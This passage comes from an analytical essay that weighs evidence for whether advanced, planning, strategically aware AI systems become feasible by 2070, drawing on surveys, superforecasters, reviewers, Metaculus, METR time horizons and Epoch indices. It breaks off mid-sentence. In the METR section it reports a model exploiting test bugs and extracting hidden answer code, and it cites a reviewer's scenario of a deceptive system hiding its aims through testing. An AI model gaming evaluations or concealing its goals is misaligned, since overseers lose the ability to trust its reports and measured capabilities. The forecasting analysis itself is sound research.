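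The forecast dates for HLMI have also moved earlier in every survey since the first, though by only a year in 2022. Forecasters who make full use of their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should revise now. Three moves in the same direction might be chance, but they are also consistent with researchers reacting too slowly to progress. The most recent answers predate the systems of 2025 and 2026.

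A newer poll suggests that researchers' opinions have kept shifting. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22% said that AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have given both answers, so they either expect the breakthrough soon or gave inconsistent answers. The poll is small, the report doesn't explain how Cybernews chose the researchers, and AGI in this sense is easier to achieve than HLMI. The poll can't replace the AI Impacts surveys, but it's a reason to doubt that their median would still be 2042.

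### From HLMI to APS systems

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a harder milestone than advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems, and some of the work it covers, such as military strategy, requires making plans and understanding power. A researcher's probability for HLMI by a given year is therefore roughly a minimum for their probability of APS systems by that year.

How far above that minimum to go depends on how likely APS systems are in a world where HLMI is still out of reach in 2070, perhaps because robots can't yet rewire a house. For illustration, take a researcher who puts 40% on this. With the 2023 forecast for HLMI, the probability of APS systems by 2070 is:

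0.65 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.79

If the researcher instead starts from the forecast for full automation, it is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

Carlsmith's 65% lies between the survey's answers to two almost equivalent questions. Those answers differ by 21 percentage points, so Carlsmith's advice to give the specific numbers little weight still holds for the later surveys.

The HLMI figure also needs a small reduction because it is conditional on nothing badly disrupting science, a condition the feasibility premise doesn't include. For example, a 10% chance of a disruption serious enough to keep APS systems out of reach until 2070 would lower the estimate from 79% to 71% (0.79 × 0.90).

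Some of the survey's narrower questions are closer to Carlsmith's definition because they concern particular skills, such as finding and patching a security flaw or writing a machine-learning paper. AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, which is more precise than Carlsmith's wording about what is possible and affordable. In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 such tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem. Evidence from 2026 suggests that both are easier for AI than wiring a house.

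## Superforecasters, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Twenty-one superforecasters gave a probability for APS systems, which none of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, picks superforecasters for their unusually accurate past forecasts, mostly of geopolitical events a few months to a few years away. In September 2022 it had the 21 review Carlsmith's report and put a probability on each premise. Carlsmith describes the project, which Open Philanthropy paid for, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

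### What the superforecasters thought of the premise

In the first round, the superforecasters worked alone. Their probabilities that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%, close to Carlsmith's 65%. Good Judgment classed ten of the superforecasters as AI experts.

| Probability of feasibility by 2070 | AI experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2 | 3 |
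| 35% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% to 70% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% or more | 5 | 4 |

Seven people answered 35% or lower, 14 answered 60% or higher, and nobody answered in between, so the respondents look more like two camps than one group with a typical opinion. The AI experts had a higher median than the others (75% against 60%), but they also gave two of the three lowest answers.

The camps may have read Carlsmith's definition differently, though the choice of reading made little difference to feasibility for at least one of the AI experts. This expert gave two forecasts for every question, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them to get the 91.5%. Since neither forecast can be above 100%, the lower one must have been at least 83%.

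After the first round, Good Judgment posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. It reopened the questions for a last update in May 2023, when the median of each forecaster's latest forecast was 80%. The discussion may have persuaded some of the doubters, but Carlsmith was told that other superforecasters had joined by then, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the first round. The published medians can't show how much of the rise came from the discussion, the new forecasters or the news.

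The superforecasters were more confident of this premise than Carlsmith, though much less worried about the later ones. They also forecast AGI, which they treated as a considerably harder milestone, giving it a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

Carlsmith says the 80% for APS systems and the 40% for AGI are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. If a world with AGI could also build APS systems, someone who accepts both figures must give a 40% chance that by 2070 APS systems are feasible but AGI does not exist. The chance of no AGI by 2070 is 60%, so they must also put the probability that APS systems are feasible, given no AGI, at 0.40/0.60, or about 67%.

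That opinion is coherent for someone who expects machines to overtake the best scientists and hackers decades before they can do everything else. But it's a strong opinion about the order of events, and the superforecasters may never have considered it in those terms. They answered the APS question while reviewing a long report about APS systems, and they answered the AGI questions separately, so the framing may explain part of the gap.

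### The reviewers Open Philanthropy commissioned

Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Carlsmith collected the ones he could publish in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers gave a figure for feasibility by 2070:

| Credence | Reviewer |
|---|---|
| 10% | Wallace |
| 25% | Aschenbrenner |
| 30% | Garfinkel |
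| 55% | Tarsney |
| 65% | Lifland, Nanda |
| 75% | Levinstein, Thorstad |
| 77% | Kokotajlo |
| 85% | Soares |
| 90% | An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team |
| Over 99%, or possibly over 0.99% | An anonymous academic computer scientist |

The median is 70%, or 65% if the last reviewer meant about 1%. Thorstad gives 75%, even though he thinks the argument's conclusion is extremely unlikely. He rejects the argument at later steps.

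Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), whose answer was among the lowest, thought in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that most of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness. Planning over long periods seemed to him much harder than matching people at language, so he put "a substantially lower probability" on APS systems than on human-level AI in general. He reasoned in part that a deceptive system would have to appear harmless through extensive testing and years of deployment before it revealed its aims.

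This reverses the superforecasters' view that APS systems were about twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Aschenbrenner seems to have been forecasting a harder event than the premise describes. Carlsmith replied that he did have sophisticated planning in mind, but not only deception, and his definition requires less than years of successful deceit. The systems of late 2026 also count against Aschenbrenner's ordering, because the main doubt about them is whether they meet the advanced capabilities condition, which worried him less.

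Ben Garfinkel gave 30% in his *Alignment report reviewer questions* but didn't explain the number. His comments on the definition suggest one possible source of doubt, which is that individuals mostly don't perform the tasks on Carlsmith's list alone. Developing the International Space Station, for example, took thousands of people with different skills and a great deal of software. If outperforming the best humans at engineering means replacing a network like that, the premise requires far more than a machine that beats any single engineer. Carlsmith agreed that individuals mostly don't perform these tasks alone, and the definition allows either reading.

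Garfinkel's other doubt was whether powerful planning would emerge in a neural network just from making it bigger and training it for longer. He suggested that models performing dramatically better when given more time to think would be evidence that it could. Developers have since built such models. Todd lists the use of extra computation when answering as one of four drivers of recent progress, and says it has kept working so far. Someone who gave 30% partly because of this doubt would now have to give a higher probability.

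The philosopher David Wallace gave the lowest estimate, 10%. He expected long timelines, and he suspected that developers could not learn to build APS systems without also learning how an AI's goals and motivations work. If so, they could not simply scale up methods they don't understand, and would need a good deal of science first. Progress since then has mostly come from methods that developers understand poorly, but they may still need that understanding to build APS systems.

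Five of the twelve (Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Lifland, Thorstad and the computer scientist) asked for a clearer account of planning or strategic awareness, or were uneasy about the definition. Some of the spread in the table must therefore come from different interpretations of the terms.

### An argument about 2030

The most detailed exchange about timing took place in the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, between Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median year for APS systems was 2030.

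Kokotajlo's argument starts from a training run that uses only the ideas of 2020 but a trillion times more compute than the largest runs of about that year. This is an increase of twelve factors of ten, from roughly 10^23 FLOP to 10^35. Kokotajlo argued that someone who puts 80% on this being enough should put at least 40% on the first six factors being enough. A much lower figure would imply that the first six factors would achieve almost nothing and that success would depend on the last few. To justify it, a forecaster would have to be very good at telling apart two similar and equally outlandish training runs, one of which would succeed and the other fail, and Kokotajlo thought nobody could do this.

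Carlsmith came to accept something close to this, but only for people who start at 80%. His own figures were 65% for twelve factors and 25% for six, from which he estimated about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030.

One objection is that the same reasoning would have produced false alarms in any earlier decade. Kokotajlo answered that before 2010 nobody had trends showing that larger networks work better, and the computation used in training was growing so slowly that forecasters would have expected it to increase by only one or two factors of ten in a decade. By the time he was writing, they could expect five or six. This is a good reason to think something was unusually likely to happen in the 2020s, but it doesn't show that the result would be an APS system.

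By the end, the two agreed that the scaling trends would probably continue for a while. They disagreed about whether a machine that predicts text as well as a person and beats people at multiple-choice tests would be anywhere near an APS system.

In the simplified example of effective compute, the largest training run of 2025 was already equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Carlsmith put 25% on that amount and expected developers to reach it around 2030. If those illustrative numbers are roughly right and the systems of 2026 don't qualify, he should shift some probability to larger amounts of computation. But developers would also reach those larger amounts sooner than he expected, so it's not clear that his figure for 2070 should fall.

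Kokotajlo gives 50% by 2030 and 77% by 2070, which leaves only 27 percentage points for the forty years in between. If APS systems are still infeasible in 2030, his probability for 2070 drops to 0.27/0.50, or 54%. Carlsmith gives 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2070, so his drops to 0.45/0.80, or 56%. The two would then almost agree about 2070, despite their very different forecasts for 2030.

### Panels that forecast AGI

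The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two larger exercises, neither of which asked about APS systems. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists forecast various threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, some specialists still disagreed significantly with the superforecasters about extinction after debating it.

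Some participants have doubted that much arguing happened. One commented under Carlsmith's post that most superforecasters in the tournament did not engage deeply with the arguments, and that "barely any arguing happened" in the commenter's own subgroup. Another found it tedious to restate the same scepticism for dozens of slightly different questions. These are two people's impressions of a large event, but if they are typical, the tournament is weaker evidence than it seems about whether informed people can settle disagreements over AI by talking.

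FRI's current exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI experts repeatedly and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Todd, who joined in August 2025, describes his forecasts for it as "formal (if rushed)". The panel defines AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals at every desk job. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which FRI published in June 2026, reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

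It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but 2050 is the median only in the cases where AGI arrives this century. The probability of AGI by 2050 is the chance that it arrives at all before 2100 multiplied by the chance that it has come by 2050 if it does:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the experts' answers imply about 40% by 2050. Their overall median must be later than that.

From the answers we know only that the probability for 2070 is between 40%, the figure for 2050, and 80%, the figure for 2100. Narrowing that range requires a guess about how the probability rises between those years. If it rose evenly, 16 of the 40 percentage points added between 2050 and 2100 would come before 2070, giving 56%, and the overall median would be about 2062. Forecasters usually put more of the remaining probability in the earlier decades, so the true figure for 2070 is probably somewhat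 higher than 56%.

Combining medians like this is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question needn't have the median answer to the other. Here are three invented panellists:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the middle panellist's probability of AGI by 2050 is only 20%. A real panel is unlikely to produce such a large gap, and FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

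Even so, LEAP's experts look much more confident about AGI than Good Judgment's superforecasters did three years earlier. In 2023, the superforecasters put 40% on AGI by 2070, while the LEAP experts' 2026 forecasts imply the same probability by 2050. The two groups were made up of different people and used different definitions of AGI, so the comparison doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind. The LEAP question also depends on what a panel will agree to call AGI, which may lag behind what machines can do.

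LEAP's figure is a rough minimum for the feasibility premise. It is rough because a system could meet FRI's standard without outperforming the best scientist or strategist at anything. But a system with that breadth, running in many copies at high speed, would very probably beat the best humans at something that brings power.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, by contrast, anyone can forecast and change their forecast at any time. For a question about a date, each person submits a probability distribution over possible dates. The platform averages everyone's latest distributions, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the result. A few dozen active users can therefore move the published date, even when the page shows nearly two thousand forecasters.

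In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the "weakly general" AI question and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both forecasts predate the autumn's results in mathematics.

The median date for the weaker question first moved from 2038 to 2027, then slipped by about a year between 2023 and 2026, even though AI systems improved enormously in that time. The question's wording probably explains some of this. It requires a single system to pass a set of unrelated tests, and a company has little reason to make one system do them all. The forecast therefore depends partly on when a developer will choose to try.

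The general AI question has the same problem, and its robotics test is irrelevant to APS systems. A median of 2032 implies a probability of at least 50% by 2070, and surely much more unless many forecasters think AGI will never be built. However, the platform's users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast its date.

### Does skill at short-range questions carry over?

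The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought the project's data were important evidence on how to make accurate predictions. He is also the reviewer whose median for APS systems was 2030, so someone can respect the method without accepting the cautious forecasts that superforecasters tend to give about AI.

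Defenders of superforecasters point out that these forecasters weren't experts in geopolitics either, but still did better than professional intelligence analysts by combining other people's opinions well, including those of experts. Anyone forecasting AI can do the same, because the surveys of AI researchers are public. But the comparison with analysts may overstate the superforecasters' skill. People tend to trust information more when it is secret, and analysts who made that mistake would have been easier to beat than AI researchers are.

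Forecasters also have advantages in geopolitics that they lack in AI. Most adults have read about wars and elections all their lives, so even an amateur starts with a passable idea of how they go. Past events also supply base rates, so someone forecasting whether a government will fall this year can count how often similar governments fell. No comparable set of cases exists for a machine that outperforms the best scientists, and Davidson's reference classes show how much the answer depends on which substitutes a forecaster picks. Superforecasters can learn from a mistake about an election within months, but they will discover a mistake about 2070 too late for the lesson to be useful.

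Carlsmith says he has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters on the overall risk, because their written arguments did little to persuade him and their record on long-range questions is less proven. But he also sees a problem with judging them by their arguments, because good forecasters may differ from other people more in how they weigh considerations than in which ones they notice. A written review hardly shows this skill, so an unimpressive review could still come with an accurate forecast.

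His doubt about the superforecasters' long-range record also applies where they agree with him. A reader who discounts their low estimate of the risk because 2070 is too far away can't cite their 80% estimate as strong support for the feasibility premise.

Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, thinks the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together, so it is a mistake to set them against each other. He also complains that much of the research critics cite doesn't include superforecasters. Ten of the 21 superforecasters in Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's premises were AI experts, yet the answers still ranged from 5% to 91.5%. Combining both kinds of knowledge in one group, or even in one person, therefore doesn't guarantee agreement.

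Using superforecasters' record here means extrapolating from geopolitics to AI and from months to decades. Only the first extrapolation has been tested much. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. This counts against them on short-range AI questions, though the forecasts are far from independent because they all concern the same burst of progress.

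It is much less relevant to the second leap. A superforecaster who expected APS systems in 2050 and now thinks 2040 more likely has made a ten-year error, but both dates fall well before 2070. Such an error matters far more for the superforecasters who gave APS systems a 5% or 10% chance by 2070, because their answers depend on progress being slow for nearly half a century.

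## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Measurements of existing systems give an idea of how slow progress would have to be for APS systems to remain infeasible until 2070. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the person.

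### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a few seconds of work to more than eight hours. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) METR then has an AI model attempt each task six times, with software that lets the model use tools, and scores the attempts automatically.

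Models fail more often at longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time, which comes to:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

L is how long the task takes people, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80%. METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

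The table shows some of the main points. The figure for GPT-2 comes from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, and the figures for GPT-3.5 and o1 come from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR. The others come from METR's (2026) announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks.

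| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
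| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts and on the tasks used. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days for models since 2019 (which it rounds to seven months), 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. With the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's, which made the line steeper. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). Reasonable doubling times are therefore four months for a fast version of the trend and seven months for a slow one.

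The measurements have become much less certain since February. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

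### Running the trend forward

If the doubling time D stays constant, the horizon after a time t is:

future horizon = (horizon now) × 2^(t/D)

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would take two and a half years, until mid-2028, if it doubles every four months, or a little over four years, until mid-2030, if it doubles every seven months.

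For the horizon to reach a work-year only in 2070, those 7.4 doublings would have to take 44 years, or about six years each. That is ten times the slower of the two doubling times. Even a much more pessimistic measure has grown faster than that. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The models managed tasks that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate it would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours in about 2041.

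So a forecast about 2070 depends very little on whether the doubling time is four months or seven, and much more on whether the measured horizons are roughly right and whether a system with a one-year horizon would be an APS system.

### How wrong could the horizons be?

METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. A model that solves most of the hardest tasks could have a time horizon slightly longer than those tasks or much longer, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

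The human times are also uncertain for shorter tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation to estimate its effect. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every point on the plot moves up equally and the slope stays the same. The slope would change if METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

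A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date of a work-year horizon by five to eight months.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a problem that does affect the slope. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Fithian dropped this assumption, difficulty barely changed between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up since 2024 may therefore come from the scale rather than faster progress.

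Cheating causes the largest error. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

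The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is a year and a half of progress at four months a doubling. That makes it very hard to say whether the trend sped up or slowed down in 2026, but it is a small error for a forecast that extends to 2070. (It is also awkward to count every exploit as a simple failure here, since breaking into the test is a modest example of the hacking that Carlsmith lists among the tasks that bring power.)

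### Would a system with a long horizon be an APS system?

A one-year horizon would be very good evidence of agentic planning. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody could do a year of such work without making and revising plans. The horizon provides no direct evidence about strategic awareness, because the tasks give a model little reason to consider what it could do with more power over people.

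The link with advanced capabilities is the weakest part of the argument, partly because of reliability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A system that succeeds half the time is very useful to someone who checks its work and discards the failures. Commercial use without a checker requires a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%, according to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus' blog.

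METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks. Extending its curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable, but it gives a rough idea of how much longer we might wait for high reliability. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If they do, the 99% horizon would stay about 11 doublings behind the 50% horizon and reach a work-year between about 2032 and 2037.

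An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks the model can do. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Carlsmith requires capability at only some set of tasks, so a model that reliably does the right third could qualify even with a mediocre average.

The tasks are also much tidier than most real work. METR rated their messiness on a scale of 0 to 16, and Second Thoughts reports that they averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. METR did find that models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, but none of its tasks were very messy.

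A more serious gap for APS systems is that none of METR's original tasks involved other agents, and very few penalised mistakes. Hacking a defended network, winning a war and outmanoeuvring a business rival all involve opponents who respond, and a mistake can alert them. A long horizon on METR's tasks is much better evidence of engineering ability than of the ability to do any of these things.

METR also compares models with skilled professionals, while an APS system has to outperform the best people. Someone exceptional might finish a contractor's year of work in a month, or do something the contractor never could. The scale can't measure tasks that no person has completed, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the end of 2025. A model can therefore have an unimpressive time horizon and still outperform everyone at something important.

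### Evidence from real work

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for work that their researchers hand to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

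The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend predicts horizons 33 and 41 times longer, and he finds that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from comparing AI with different people. METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even without adjusting for this, a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or about three years at the slower rate.

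Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more because it concerns the slope. OpenAI's four figures allow a crude check. We can fit a METR-style curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. By this estimate, agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling about every 19 months.

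Two success rates a month are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of tasks that these rates cover. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate the improvement. Still, Naam seems to be right that reliability in real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings, so at 19 months each, agents would do a work-year with 80% reliability in about 2047. That would be much later than a forecast of APS systems by 2030 implies, but still more than twenty years before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

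### Does any horizon amount to full automation?

A work-year is a convenient round number, and reaching it need not mark any special change. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The same would be true of a work-year horizon, about 2,000 hours, measured on the same kind of task.

If a system beat people at tasks of every length, its success rate would never fall to 50% and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never becomes infinite, but full automation could still happen if the horizon eventually grows faster than exponentially, or if some finite horizon is enough because long projects consist of shorter ones. A scientist's career takes about 80,000 hours, but a system that could divide it sensibly into months and do any one of them wouldn't need an 80,000-hour horizon.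 Carlsmith also counts many systems working together as one.

The division itself takes judgement, though, and models were weakest at judgement in METR's new tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its researchers' job. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A model that could carry out plans of any length but couldn't tell which were worth carrying out would have a very long horizon on METR's older tasks, but would still need a person to direct its research.

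### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative to the time horizon combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A method like this has to estimate how hard the tests are and how able the models are at the same time. For example, Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics alone, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

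1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If two models were evaluated on different tests, the method can still compare them through other models that were evaluated on both.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, this gives a doubling time of just over four months, so the ECI and the time horizon show roughly the same recent pace. The two measures aren't independent, since developers train their models for the kinds of tasks that appear in both.

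A shortage of long tasks in one task set affects the ECI less than METR's time horizon, but the ECI's units have no meaning outside the index. GPT-5 scores 150. Adding 14 points a year would give about 780 by 2070, and nobody knows what a system with that score could do. A forecaster can at least compare a time horizon of one work-year with Carlsmith's definition.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. A straight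 line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon means that the horizon itself grows exponentially.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and measured the error. It then added one more model to the early data and repeated the process.

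On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that speed up. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after a one-off jump. A single straight line best predicted the fourth measure, WeirdML. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in training. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

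This is good evidence that progress on programming and mathematics sped up around 2024. Both are easy to train for because a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI says the speed-up may not extend to other work. The evidence about the future is weaker than the word "acceleration" suggests. Two straight lines with different slopes describe a single change of speed, followed by steady progress. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, but the forecasts diverge enormously over a decade.

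### Straight, bending or steepening

The case for extrapolating along a straight line on a log scale is that METR found exponential growth fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. It also found roughly the same seven-month doubling time in nine benchmarks from other fields, including robotics and self-driving, although the horizons differ widely.

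One argument for a slowdown is that reasoning models may have produced a temporary boost. Developers increased reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, from a small share of their computation, and they can't repeat such an increase once it takes up a large share. The trend might then return to doubling every seven months. Lee also says the jump to Opus 4.6 may be partly a statistical artifact, given its wide confidence interval. METR sees no slowdown in the data so far, but it warns that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so we can't use the data to work out where a ceiling might be.

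The main evidence for steepening comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos rather than a faster trend, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR, which analysed the data, is more cautious, warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

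The steepening case deserves some weight in forecasts for the next few years, especially if AI's help with research explains the change. For 2070, a slowdown matters more, and these tests provide little evidence about it. Epoch AI tested predictions at most a year ahead, and METR's whole series covers about seven years. The data we have now would look the same whether growth stops in 2032 or continues. A forecaster who thinks the trend will stop short of APS systems therefore needs a reason from outside the benchmarks, such as a limit on what developers can build or a kind of work that their training methods can't teach.

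## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at about the same rate. This assumption could fail if AI systems do a large share of AI research, because each improvement would help produce the next one sooner. Forecasters have built models of this feedback loop, and in November 2026 METR published detailed outside evidence that it has begun at one company.

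### How the loop works

Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. But researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. They are also limited by the computing power available to test their ideas, since better software doesn't supply more chips.

A simple equation for this is:

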